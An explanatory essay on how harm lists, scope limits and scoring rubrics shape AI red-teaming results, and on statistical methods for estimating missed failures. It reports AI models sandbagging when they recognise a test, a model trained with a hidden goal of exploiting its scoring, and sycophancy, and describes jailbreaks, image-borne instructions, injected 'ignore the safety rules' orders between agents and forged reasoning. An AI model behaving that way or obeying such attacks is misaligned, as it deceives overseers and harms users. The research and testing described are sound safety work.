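Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) distinguish this work from running safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. They argue that benchmarks measure "preexisting notions of harm", while a new ability can bring a harm that nobody has yet written prompts for. For example, the team suspected that newer models might be more persuasive than older ones. It bypassed a newer model's safeguards and connected the model to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software, producing a working prototype of an automated phone scammer. A red team's own list of harm categories can become outdated in the same way if nobody revises it.

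Microsoft's testers also play ordinary users who run into trouble by accident. A list that covers only attackers would leave out much of what went wrong with GPT-4o, because the people it flattered were not trying to make it fail.

Many lists of harm categories are based on older lists. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets of adversarial prompts. Ten had reused existing datasets, and they generally adopted the definitions of harm along with the prompts. One interviewee identified offensive replies with a classifier from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a Meta project whose testers had to disregard factual errors. Anyone who uses that classifier to decide what counts as a failure will probably exclude factual errors too.

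People also make their own choices about which harms to include. One interviewee picked mostly prompts about illegal activities because he considered them more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another's team gathered a list of social stigmas from publications and by asking people, then kept only those that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A third considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published classification of risks. A dataset can meet that standard and still omit harms that the classification leaves out.

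The interviewees rarely challenged definitions they had inherited, although one removed 100 copyright prompts from a well-known dataset because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them. Others worked from real conversations, and one team sorted users' attempts to corrupt a social chatbot into six types after reading them. Another team fixed 22 categories before its testers began. According to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, categories drawn up afterwards can capture surprises but depend more on the judgement of the person sorting.

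All 22 interviewees had backgrounds in computer science, most were doctoral students, and only three worked in industry. None had done red teaming with specialists from outside computing. Companies that employ lawyers and doctors to write their lists of harm categories may leave out different failures.

### When the defenders have seen the list

A list of harms can also lose value because the people defending the system have read it. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or closely related work. They argue that defenders who know the listed risks in advance often strengthen the system against them, so testers find fewer failures in those categories. This benefits users, since the purpose of a list is to get harms fixed. But if testers then keep to the same list, a low failure count mainly confirms that the fixes worked.

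The evidence for this effect is thin. Ren and colleagues support it with one tester's account, in which a manager told the team to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any strategy documented online. That instruction was about methods of attack, not kinds of harm. The manager's assumption could also be wrong, and a team that always looks for something new may never check whether an old weakness is gone.

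The interviews give firmer evidence of how much a word list can narrow testing. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat any of them. At a social media company, four people each monitored part of a keyword list, and their discussions didn't go beyond the assigned words. Testers working this way could easily miss a reply that humiliates someone in polite language.

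Regulation can lead companies to test for nothing beyond such a list. An employee of an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second least compliant firm in its industry because regulators were unlikely to single it out. By contrast, a product manager working on AI for schools said his team doesn't usually call misleading content "harmful", only "not good", but wants to test for it anyway because the users are children. These are individual accounts, and more than half of the interviewees had less than a year's experience, so they show what can happen but not how common it is.

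### What people with other definitions find

The STAR exercise assigned its testers 15 demographic groups defined by race and gender. Graduates of South Korea's regional universities would not have appeared on that list, although many of them face prejudice when they look for work or a partner. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 20 people who had experienced this prejudice made 82 attempts to get chatbots to express it. They judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

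Participants drew on their own lives. One had worked as a private tutor and heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips about the tutor to a friend. In that role, the chatbot called the tutor shabby and lacking in confidence, though the prompt had suggested neither.

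Participants also marked what they found harmful in each reply. One reply could contain several kinds of harm.

| What the chatbot did | Times recorded |
|---|---|
| Assumed that regional universities or their graduates were inferior | 35 |
| Described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it | 27 |
| Imitated realistically how people voice the prejudice | 25 |
| Added prejudices that the tester had not mentioned | 17 |
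| Stated the prejudice as plain truth | 17 |
| Offered to make the content more prejudiced | 11 |
| Sympathised with a prejudiced remark | 7 |

The first two rows account for 45% of the harms recorded, and neither type of harm requires an insult. For example, some replies treated discrimination as a given and advised people to overcome it by their own efforts. A tester working from a list headed "hate speech" might well leave such replies unreported.

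However, no outsiders did the same task, so the study can't show how much they would have missed. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did, which makes a difference between the two groups plausible here. The researchers also named the stereotype in advance, so the results show what people with relevant experience recognise when given a topic, but not whether they would have raised it in a general exercise.

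A competition at a US university left the definition more open. Students and staff could use any public AI tool, in any language, to try to get biased output, and they explained the bias in their own words (Guo, Venkit and colleagues, *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*). Over three weeks in autumn 2023, 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts.

In later interviews, nine entrants defined bias in different ways, with most describing output that left groups out or repeated stereotypes. One entrant, who defined it as an unjustified preference for a particular outcome, had asked a language model whether to hire a student or a language model for a data analysis job, and it chose the language model. Few lists of groups to protect from bias would include humans as a whole, so a tester working from such a list could miss this failure.

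Guo and colleagues sorted the entries they could reproduce into eight types: gender; race, ethnicity and religion; age; disability; language; history; culture; and politics. In some unusual entries, models placed dialect speakers in smaller homes than speakers of the standard language, and described Harvard graduates more warmly than graduates of other well-regarded universities. The second bias resembles the one in the Korean study, and an ordinary list of demographic groups would probably miss it too. But many entries concerned familiar problems, such as assuming that engineers are men. Letting people define bias for themselves seems to have added some variety, while most of the effort went to well-known kinds.

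The researchers reproduced bias with 53 of the 66 prompts they retested, though their standard was generous. For prompts that asked for a story or other free text, one biased reply from any of nine models counted as a reproduction. For prompts that offered two options, a model had to choose the same option in more than 70% of runs, but a model can also choose consistently because the choice is justified.

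### What each kind of scope limit can hide

A tester with a list of categories can still wander off it, unless the rules forbid that. A scope limit removes that option.

*Language.* Most red-teaming datasets use English prompts, according to Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. One of their interviewees asked whether using a phone for a long time affects eyesight. The English answer said it would inevitably ruin the person's vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind. The Chinese answer dismissed the worry and encouraged unlimited use. An English-only test would have missed this false reassurance. Testing each language separately can also miss failures, since another interviewee found that sentences mixing several languages were effective attacks on models that handled a single language safely.

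*Conversation length.* Nineteen of the 22 interviewees studied only single prompts and replies. A model may refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions but supply them after a conversation that hides the purpose. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite research by Singhania and others that found some models 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English. In the Korean study, attacks averaged 6.7 turns, and the longest took 26. Even a generous turn limit may miss effects that build up across conversations. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it has no evidence of a broad effect. A tester who starts each session with a blank account would miss that kind of failure.

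*Topics per conversation.* Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 were not supposed to cover several topics in one conversation. The rule presumably made conversations easier to classify, but it could hide failures that arise when the subject changes. For example, a user might mention a nut allergy, spend twenty minutes planning a holiday and then ask for a cake recipe. A model that has lost track of the allergy may suggest almonds, but a tester who has to stay on one subject would not discover this.

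STAR's red teamers couldn't upload documents, and limiting testers to text can hide failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a model that accepts both text and images. It usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when they placed the malicious instructions on top of an image. A team limited to typing would have reported fairly strong safeguards.

Scope limits can also leave out some versions of a model. OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for products that introduce risky new features. It had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and it expected the one in April 2025 to be fairly subtle. OpenAI doesn't say whether red teamers tested that update, but a policy like this can miss a change in behaviour between major releases. Testing the parts of an update separately isn't enough either. In its early assessment, OpenAI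 said that several changes had each looked beneficial alone but may have combined to cause the update's sycophancy.

A team also can't assume that a newer version is better. In the retests by Guo and colleagues, Meta's Llama models became more one-sided when choosing between two options. Their average score rose from 0.01 for Llama 2 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1, on a scale where 0 means an even split and 1 means always making the same choice. Part of the rise may reflect greater competence, because the researchers swapped the order of the options, so an older model that always picked the first one would also have scored 0.

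Testing only finished products restricts what people can object to. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues observed three public red-teaming events and interviewed 26 people. They point out that such events let the public evaluate systems companies have already built, but not shape systems still in development. For instance, a participant can report that a therapy chatbot gave a cruel answer, but has no obvious way to report that the service shouldn't use a chatbot at all. Red teaming inside companies also often comes after development, when changing the basic design is expensive.

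A short time limit favours failures that a beginner can produce. Kim and colleagues gave participants 45 minutes, and 14 of the 20 said this was too short. Most struggled at first and improved quickly after their first success, so many had only recently learned how to do the task when the session ended. A short limit may be less of a problem for experienced testers, who need less time to learn.

*Forbidden actions.* One of the testers in China worked on an AI system for weather prediction. His team produced false disaster warnings and found a way to pause the sensors that supplied the system with data. Its leaders were furious and ordered the team to stop. According to the tester, the flaw lay in the system's architecture and the defenders could not fix it. Stopping attacks on working sensors may well have been sensible, but it prevented the team from learning what else the same weakness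 allowed. The university network test had a better rule, that testers should document disruptive attacks instead of carrying them out.

### Limits that come from the company being tested

Outside researchers also work under rules they didn't write. One interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that OpenAI had banned his lab from its programming interface for violating the terms of use. The lab's red-teaming study required producing and evaluating harmful content, which a company would also expect to see from someone misusing its model.

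A company's silence can limit testing much as a ban would. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, which outsiders can use but not download. None replied, so they left those models out. Apart from one proprietary model family to which they had authorised access, they tested only models whose licences allow adversarial evaluation.

Such rules push independent testing towards models that anyone can download. A failure that occurs only in a closed product is then more likely to go unnoticed unless the company's staff, invited testers or customers find it. Companies have a reason for strict terms, since an attacker can easily claim to be a researcher. One entrant in the bias competition reported getting past a model's filters by making that claim.

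### Why test teams still need categories and limits

Testing can hurt the people who do it, and limits protect them. Participants in the Korean study were much more distressed after the task than before it, and they felt that others valued their group less, although their personal self-esteem didn't measurably change. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. This happened even though the researchers monitored participants for distress, let them stop at any time on full pay and provided a guided meditation break. They had also screened out seven applicants who showed possible signs of trauma. That was right for those applicants, but it may have excluded some of the people most hurt by the prejudice, who would have recognised its worst forms.

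Without such rules, distressing work can fall to the people least able to refuse it. Most of the organisations that Ren and colleagues heard about offered testers no formal psychological support. At one company, men who were uncomfortable checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the task to women.

The law requires some limits. Producing or storing sexual images of children can be a crime even when done to test a safeguard, so a team can't let its testers explore that area freely. Categories also let a developer check models against the specific requirements of a law, as one dataset builder did with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

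Shared categories make results comparable. Some dataset builders reused earlier researchers' prompts so that they could compare methods fairly. Adding comparability later takes more work. Guo and colleagues had to drop nine of the bias competition's 75 entries, for low quality and other reasons, and rewrite 35 as choices between two options before they could compare nine models. Ren and colleagues criticise lists but suggest that a classification of risks can help testers compare and combine strategies and so find gaps in a system's defences.

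A list also ensures that someone checks the worst outcomes. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage a system could do, given its abilities and where people will use it, and then working backwards to possible attacks. The same model poses more risk when it summarises patients' records than when it helps with creative writing, so it makes sense to require certain tests for the medical product. A team can also use this approach to decide which tests to skip. For example, a small model that doesn't understand text in a coded format such as base64 won't follow malicious instructions written in it, so the team doesn't need to test for that. The team would need to add the test back for a larger successor that can read base64.

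## How do scoring rubrics decide which findings count?

After a test, raters use a rubric to decide which conversations contain failures. The rubric can also influence testers during the test if they know how they will be scored or paid.

### One conversation under two rubrics

In an invented example, a tester asks a chatbot how a landlord can avoid renting to immigrants, and the chatbot refuses. The tester then asks for a scene from a novel in which a landlord explains this to his son. In the chatbot's scene, the father claims that immigrant families never pay on time and advises his son to tell them the flat has just been rented. The chatbot adds a note that housing discrimination is illegal.

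| | First rubric | Second rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Count any reply containing a demeaning claim about a group or usable advice on discriminating | Count a reply only if the chatbot makes the claim or gives the advice in its own voice |
| Father's claim about payment | Breaks the rule | Allowed, because a character says it |
| Father's advice about the flat | Breaks the rule | Allowed, for the same reason |
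| Note about the law | Makes no difference | Supports a pass |
| Verdict | Failure | Pass |

The choice of rubric can reverse a comparison between two versions of a model. Suppose that in 100 conversations, the old version gives a harmful reply in its own voice 20 times and through a fictional character another 30 times. The new version's figures are 10 and 45. A developer whose rubric counts both kinds of reply would see failures rise from 50 to 55 and conclude that the model had got worse, while a developer who counts only replies in the model's own voice would see failures fall from 20 to 10.

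Neither rule about fiction suits every harm. A working poison recipe is as dangerous in a story as in a plain answer, but a villain's insult in a novel may hurt nobody. The landlord's advice is closer to the recipe because a reader could follow it, so the second rubric seems too lenient here.

### How far raters agree

Raters in the STAR exercise had a written safety policy and still disagreed about whether some conversations broke it. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from definitely breaking the rule to definitely not breaking it, and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations before giving another rating. Medical professionals rated the conversations on medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those on public debate.

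Weidinger and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. STAR's raters had an alpha of 0.50 on the four-point scale and 0.47 when the researchers reduced the scale to "broken" or "not broken". If 40% of all ratings were "broken", an alpha of 0.47 would mean that two people rating the same conversation disagreed about whether it was a failure about 25% of the time, compared with 48% for two ratings picked at random.

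Weidinger and colleagues call this level of agreement reasonable and similar to that in earlier exercises. Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the instructions. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing harmful stereotypes broke a rule. They also disagreed when the model followed the rule at first but later broke it, because some raters blamed the tester for forcing or tricking it. Raters also disagreed more about conversations in which the tester had told the model to adopt a particular viewpoint.

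These disputes matter because stories and role-play were among the most successful methods at DEF CON in 2023, and role-play also did well in Walter's experiments. Raters who excuse fiction or blame the tester will throw out many of the failures these methods produce. Blaming the tester makes sense if the developer wants to know what ordinary users will encounter by accident, since few of them will spend twenty messages manipulating a chatbot. It seems odd in STAR, though, because its own instructions sometimes asked for trickery.

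STAR's procedure also let two raters disagree about whether a failure had occurred without anyone asking for a third opinion, because "probably broken" and "probably not broken" are only one step apart.

### Who applies the rubric

Weidinger and colleagues compared how members and non-members of the targeted group rated conversations about hate speech and stereotypes. The table gives the share of ratings that were "definitely broken" or "probably broken".

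| Rule | Raters outside the group | Raters in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 41% | 50% |
| Stereotypes | 41% | 44% |
| Both rules together | 39% | 45% |

The paper gives the combined figure for outsiders as 30% in its text and 39% in its table. Both look wrong, because the rate under each of the two rules is 41%, so the combined rate should also be about 41%. The result for hate speech is the most reliable, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 200. The gap for stereotypes could easily be due to chance.

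At these rates, two sets of raters applying the same written rule to 1,000 hate speech conversations would find 500 violations and 410 violations. Group members rated 62% of the conversations and outsiders rated the other 38%, so part of the gap may come from differences between the conversations.

Group members were also more likely than outsiders to mark indirect references to the group and "positive" stereotypes, such as the idea that everyone in a group is good at maths. Outsiders seemed more likely to mark a reply as a violation when the user said something prejudiced and the model didn't object, and to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason for passing a reply. An outsider might therefore have passed the landlord scene because of its closing note.

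### AI models as judges

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as not directly observable, so any attack success rate reflects one way of measuring it. Earlier research it reviews found no consensus on how to judge success. A 2025 study found that popular attacks had lower success rates under stricter criteria that split the judgement into separate parts, so lenient scoring may explain some of an attack's reputation.

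Testers who use an AI judge still need a rubric. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, for example, someone had to decide how high the judge's score must be for an attack to count as a success.

Models can also misapply a rubric. In October 2025, OpenAI reported tests of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label text according to a written policy the user supplies. The researchers gave the models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. The larger model was correct on 46.3% of texts and the smaller one on 43.6%, and both did better than GPT-5's reasoning model.

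This measure is demanding because a judge that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The reference labels also depend on how somebody read the policies. If that person excused all fiction, a judge could match the labels perfectly and still miss the landlord's advice every time. An AI judge may be more consistent than a changing group of people, but it can still consistently misread the rubric.

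### A contest with published criteria

Testers who know the criteria can plan around them. In August 2025, OpenAI invited the public to attack gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, through the competition website Kaggle. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the aim as finding "novel safety issues". The contest offered $500,000 in prizes, and its judges came from OpenAI and other leading AI developers. It attracted more than 5,900 participants and 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from MCML, a German machine-learning centre.

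Infosecurity Magazine (2025) reports that entrants had three weeks to submit up to five distinct issues in a structured format. They also had to describe their strategy and how they found each issue. The suggested topics included models that cheat on a task to get a high score, lie to achieve a goal, hide their real aims, sabotage work, misuse tools or leak data. The next table lists four of the judges' criteria and the likely effects of each on someone trying to win.

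| Criterion | Findings it favours | Findings it may discourage |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Dangerous individual failures | Small faults that add up over time |
| Breadth of harm | Failures that affect many people | Failures that affect one small group |
| Novelty | Failures nobody has reported | Known failures that nobody has fixed |
| Reproducibility | Failures that others can check | Failures that appear only occasionally |

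Judges need reproducibility to separate real failures from flukes, but an occasional failure can still harm many people. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in a thousand, a judge who tries the question ten times will probably see nothing wrong. If half a million people ask it, about 500 will get the dangerous answer. An entrant could report how often the failure occurs over thousands of attempts, but that takes more work than submitting a prompt that triggers a failure every time.

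Another OpenAI programme uses a similar criterion, paying up to $7,500 for severe, "consistently reproducible" problems in products that act on a user's behalf, according to SecurityWeek. Reports must also recommend steps or mitigations, which could discourage a tester who has found a failure but doesn't know how to fix it.

Nils Durner's contest entry shows why reproducibility is worth checking. He received an honourable mention, and the judges praised his work on "evaluation-aware sandbagging", in which a model performs worse when it recognises a test. Durner explains in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that his results varied greatly between the companies hosting the model and even between runs. He also corrected a chart on a different part of his work because a mistake in the baseline had reversed the direction of an effect. The contest's criteria had not ensured that every result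 was settled before the judges made their awards.

### What the contest left out

Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Tech Policy Press), welcomed OpenAI's red-teaming contest but criticised it for giving little emphasis to familiar harms, including misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. She also asked who decides what counts as evidence, and wanted OpenAI to explain how it would weigh different views and whether findings would lead to changes.

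One contest doesn't have to cover every harm, and a developer can check for known failures with standard tests. Weedon's criticism of the novelty rule is harder to answer. She found it unclear which vulnerabilities OpenAI already knew about and whether it had dealt with them. Entrants therefore had to guess whether a finding would count as new, and an old, unfixed failure might earn nothing.

The 2024 event at DEF CON had a clearer standard. A finding had to show a flaw that the model's public documentation did not cover, and entrants could check that documentation. A panel judged the reports, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The drawback is that a developer could reduce the number of findings by documenting more flaws, without improving the model.

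### What entrants reported

Holistic AI (2025), a company that sells AI governance software, announced that its joint team with University College London had won $50,000 as one of the ten best entries. If all ten teams won that amount, their prizes used up the whole fund. Entrants therefore had a strong reason to look for one striking discovery rather than several ordinary ones.

The team tested the model as an agent, a program that can use tools and pass tasks to other copies of itself. In one test, when the main agent handed a task to a helper, an attacker inserted an order to ignore the safety rules. This attack worked 67% of the time but always failed on the model alone. The team also reported misuse of tools and malicious data that stayed in the agent's memory. A rubric that scored only single chatbot replies would not have counted these failures.

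Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes an entry by Charles Ye and a colleague that added forged reasoning to the user's message. In one case, the forged text claimed that a user with a lucky coin could receive restricted information. The model apparently treated the text as its own reasoning about policy. An entry by Shuo Chen and his team, among the top 20 according to MCML, also attacked safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning.

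Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) found several failures in the same model and gave them new names in *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More*. None of those names appears among the suggested topics.

Weedon's list of the topics also includes manipulating a model's reasoning and sandbagging. Four of these five projects therefore overlap at least partly with a suggested topic: Holistic AI's on misusing tools, the two on reasoning, and Durner's on sandbagging. This overlap is weak evidence that the suggestions steered people. Five examples are a poor guide to more than 600 entries, especially since the judges had singled out most of the five. The topics were also broad, and many researchers would have chosen them anyway. OpenAI said it would publish a report and a set of test questions based on the confirmed findings, but even a full count by topic would need a comparison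 with people who had not seen the suggestions.

Payment rules can direct testers much more narrowly. For its GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of its questions on biological and chemical risks. The prompt had to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would receive $10,000. A prompt that worked on nine questions would not qualify for the larger prize, although it might still help someone plan an attack. The rule suits a developer who wants to know whether one trick defeats all its safeguards, but it gives testers little reason to report other problems they find.

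Paying for novelty did not improve results in Walter's experiments. The Kaggle entrants may have responded differently, because they had three weeks and were much more technically skilled than most of Walter's participants.

### Examples as an unwritten rubric

People also infer what an organiser wants from the examples in the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied this in 14 benchmarks that test how well language models understand text. Crowdworkers wrote the questions after reading instructions that contained about eight examples on average. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common wording in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' questions.

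| Benchmark | Most common wording | Share of examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO, questions on duration | "How long did…" | 100% | 88% |
| DROP | "How many yards…" or similar | 70% | 63% |
| Quoref | "What is the name…" | 36% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is…" | 29% | 15% |
| Average for all 14 | | 73% | 62% |

The match alone doesn't prove copying, because there are few natural ways to ask how long something lasted. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked ten graduate students to write questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the Quoref task, "What is the name" appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. With examples, the students also used four patterns instead of ten for duration and five instead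 of nine for Quoref.

This small experiment suggests that examples caused much of the repetition, although the 38% shows that the task itself caused some of it. Providing more examples may not help. The five benchmarks where the common wording was more frequent in the collected data than in the instructions had relatively many examples.

Parmar and colleagues also trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on questions with and without the common wording. The smaller models averaged 56.4 out of 100 on questions with it and 52.4 on questions without it, while the larger models averaged 54.8 and 53.4. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks overstate how well the models perform.

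The overstatement seems modest. The smaller models' overall score is about 54.9 if 62% of the questions use the common wording, and would be about 53.6 if only 31% did. Questions with unusual wording may also be harder for other reasons. The gap was much larger for models trained only on questions with the common wording. Among these, the smaller models' average fell from 55.9 on the common wording to 42.2 on unusual wording, and the larger models' average fell from 54.5 to 50.

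Red teamers might copy the attacks in their instructions. If the developer has already trained its model to resist those attacks, few would succeed, and the developer might overestimate the model's safety.

### Why testers still need a shared rubric

Without common criteria, a developer can't tell whether a new model fails less often or its raters have become more lenient. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that the evidence often doesn't support claims that one system is safer than another or that one attack works better. Many of these claims compare success rates that measure different things. *What Counts as Attack Success?* mentions the benchmarks HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which address this by using a single evaluator for every attack.

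A rubric is also necessary when there are more findings than anyone can act on. Judges with 600 entries and ten prizes have to rank the entries, and entrants can prepare more fairly if they know the criteria. Setting the criteria beforehand makes it harder for an organiser to dismiss an embarrassing finding.

However, a shared rubric solves only one of the two problems Chouldechova and colleagues identify. The other is low validity, meaning that a measure doesn't capture what people use it to judge. If two developers both exclude fiction, their success rates may be comparable, but neither rate will include poison recipes that a chatbot gives in a story. The need for comparison therefore justifies scoring findings with a common rubric, but not discarding those the rubric doesn't cover.

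## How can a test team find and reduce what its instructions miss?

A test team can estimate how many failures it missed, even though it can't list them. Biologists do something similar to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch are marked, the first batch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

### Estimating from the overlap between two teams

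Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, describe how software engineers use this method, called *capture-recapture*, when people read documents or code to look for defects. Two inspectors work separately, and a defect that both of them find counts as recaptured. The estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 ÷ m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of defects that each inspector found and m is the number that both found. If the inspectors find 20 and 15 defects, and ten are the same, the estimate is 30. They have found 25 between them, so about five remain.

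Software testers first tried capture-recapture in the 1970s, and *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its use in inspections to 1992. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies the method to bug reports from crowds of online testers.

The formula works only if the second inspector is just as likely to find a defect the first inspector found as any other defect. Instructions can break this condition. In an invented example, a chatbot has 100 failure types, and the developer's list names 50 of them. A team with a list finds each type on it with probability 0.6 and each type not on it with probability 0.05. The table shows the average results for three pairs of teams. In the last pair, the second team has no list and finds each type with probability 0.3.

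| | Both teams have the same list | Second team's list covers the other 50 types | Second team searches evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the first team | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Found by the second team | 32.5 | 32.5 | 30 |
| Found by both | 18.1 | 3 | 9.8 |
| Found by at least one team | 47 | 62 | 53 |
| Estimated total | 58 | 352 | 100 |

Two teams with the same list make many of the same findings because both concentrate on the same 50 types. With this much overlap, the formula gives a low estimate of how many types remain to be found. The developer would expect about 11 undiscovered types, when there are actually 53, of which 45 are not on the list.

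Complementary lists lead to more discoveries but ruin the estimate, because each team mostly finds what the other misses. The estimate also becomes very unstable. It would fall to 264 with four shared types instead of three, and rise to 528 with two.

The third pair gives the right total even though the first team's search is heavily biased. Because the second team searches evenly, its findings are a fair sample of all the failures. The first team had already found about a third of that sample, which matches the share it found of all failures. No real team searches this evenly, since open-ended testers bring their own expectations. But a second team that has never seen the list will probably come closer than one that has.

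Estimating the two groups of types separately partly fixes this. When the teams have complementary lists, it gives the correct estimate of 50 for each group, but each estimate depends on only one or two shared types. When they have the same list, there is about an 88% chance that they share no unlisted type, and the formula would then divide by zero.

### How well the estimates work in practice

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on eight inspections of requirements documents by software professionals at NASA. The researchers checked the estimates against defects known from the documents' later history. Most versions estimated too few defects, and none was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the better versions were typically wrong by 5% to 16%.

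These inspectors had no special reading instructions, so a shared list can't explain the underestimates. Some defects are harder for everyone to find. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software work doesn't fully meet. A shared list of harm categories would worsen the problem by making unlisted failures harder for everyone to find.

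A wrong estimate of the total number of defects can still lead to the right decision about when to stop inspecting. *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) gives the example of a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors have found 20. An estimate of 24 is too low, but an organisation that wants to find at least 57% of defects would still be correct to stop, because the inspectors have found about 83% of the estimated total and 67% of the actual total.

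In the chatbot example, the same 57% threshold leads to the wrong decision for both pairs of teams that use lists. The pair with the same list appears to have found 80% of failure types, so the developer stops testing, but the true figure is 47% and more than half remain undiscovered. The pair with complementary lists appears to have found only 18%, so the developer wastes some time on further testing, although the pair has already found 62%.

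El Emam and Laitenberger simulated 48 combinations of defect difficulty and inspector ability. The best method for two inspectors was a correction by the statistician Chapman, which adds one to each count before applying the formula and subtracts one at the end. In the chatbot example, it gives totals of 58 and 280, so it doesn't solve the problem. Their simulations didn't cover complementary lists, because they applied each inspector's ability equally to every defect.

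### Estimating the chance of a new failure

A related method, the *Good-Turing estimate*, estimates how likely the next conversation is to reveal a new type of failure. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of conversations. If 1,000 conversations have produced 20 types that appeared only once, the chance is about 2%. *STADS* (2018) applies this method to software testing, treating failures like undiscovered species.

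Testers who check the basic estimate repeatedly may stop when it happens to look low. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check it and whenever they stop.

Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, in which software had sorted the failures into 538 types. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new type. Using an AI judge with occasional checks against reliable labels reduced the number of reliable labels needed to 896 but increased the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

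The guarantee applies only if the sessions resemble later use, or if the developer can calculate how they differ from it. A red team that works from a list of harms usually meets neither condition, because nobody knows how much more often it raises a subject than users will. The team's estimate would show whether more testing under the same instructions is likely to reveal anything new. A low estimate could mean that those instructions will lead to few new discoveries, even though the chatbot still has many other failures.

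The labels must also be able to capture every kind of failure. If a rubric excludes factual errors, they will never appear as a new type of failure, however many sessions the team runs. Li and colleagues' data has a similar gap because they counted every session with a high success score as free of failures. If an agent completed its task but deleted a user's file along the way, they might not have counted the deletion as a failure.

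### Planting failures

A failure that a team doesn't report may still exist. How much the silence tells a developer depends on the team's chance of finding the failure if it is there. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a formula for this:

odds of a problem after a clean test = odds before × (1 − q1) ÷ (1 − q0)

Here q1 is the chance that the test reports the problem when it exists, and q0 is the chance that it reports the problem when it doesn't. Suppose a developer in the chatbot example thinks a failure type has a 50% chance of existing, and the team never raises false alarms. If one team doesn't report the failure, that probability falls to 29% when the type is on the list, but only to 49% when it isn't.

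A test team can measure q1 by planting known failures. Harlan Mills proposed this method for software in 1972, according to Briand and colleagues. A developer adds artificial defects, sees what share of them testers find, and assumes that testers have found the same share of the real ones. Critics objected that artificial defects are much easier to find than real ones.

The choice of planted failures can also repeat the bias in the instructions. If the chatbot's developer plants 20 failures of the kinds on its list, one team will find about 12, or 60%. The team will also find 32.5 real types, so the developer will estimate a total of 54. If ten of the planted failures are of unlisted kinds, the team will find only 6.5 of the 20, and the estimate will be 100, the true total. Someone who hasn't seen the list should therefore choose what to plant.

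AI researchers have planted failures in whole models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which four teams of people examined a model without knowing that its training had given it a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored. Three teams discovered the objective. Such exercises need many skilled people, who can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

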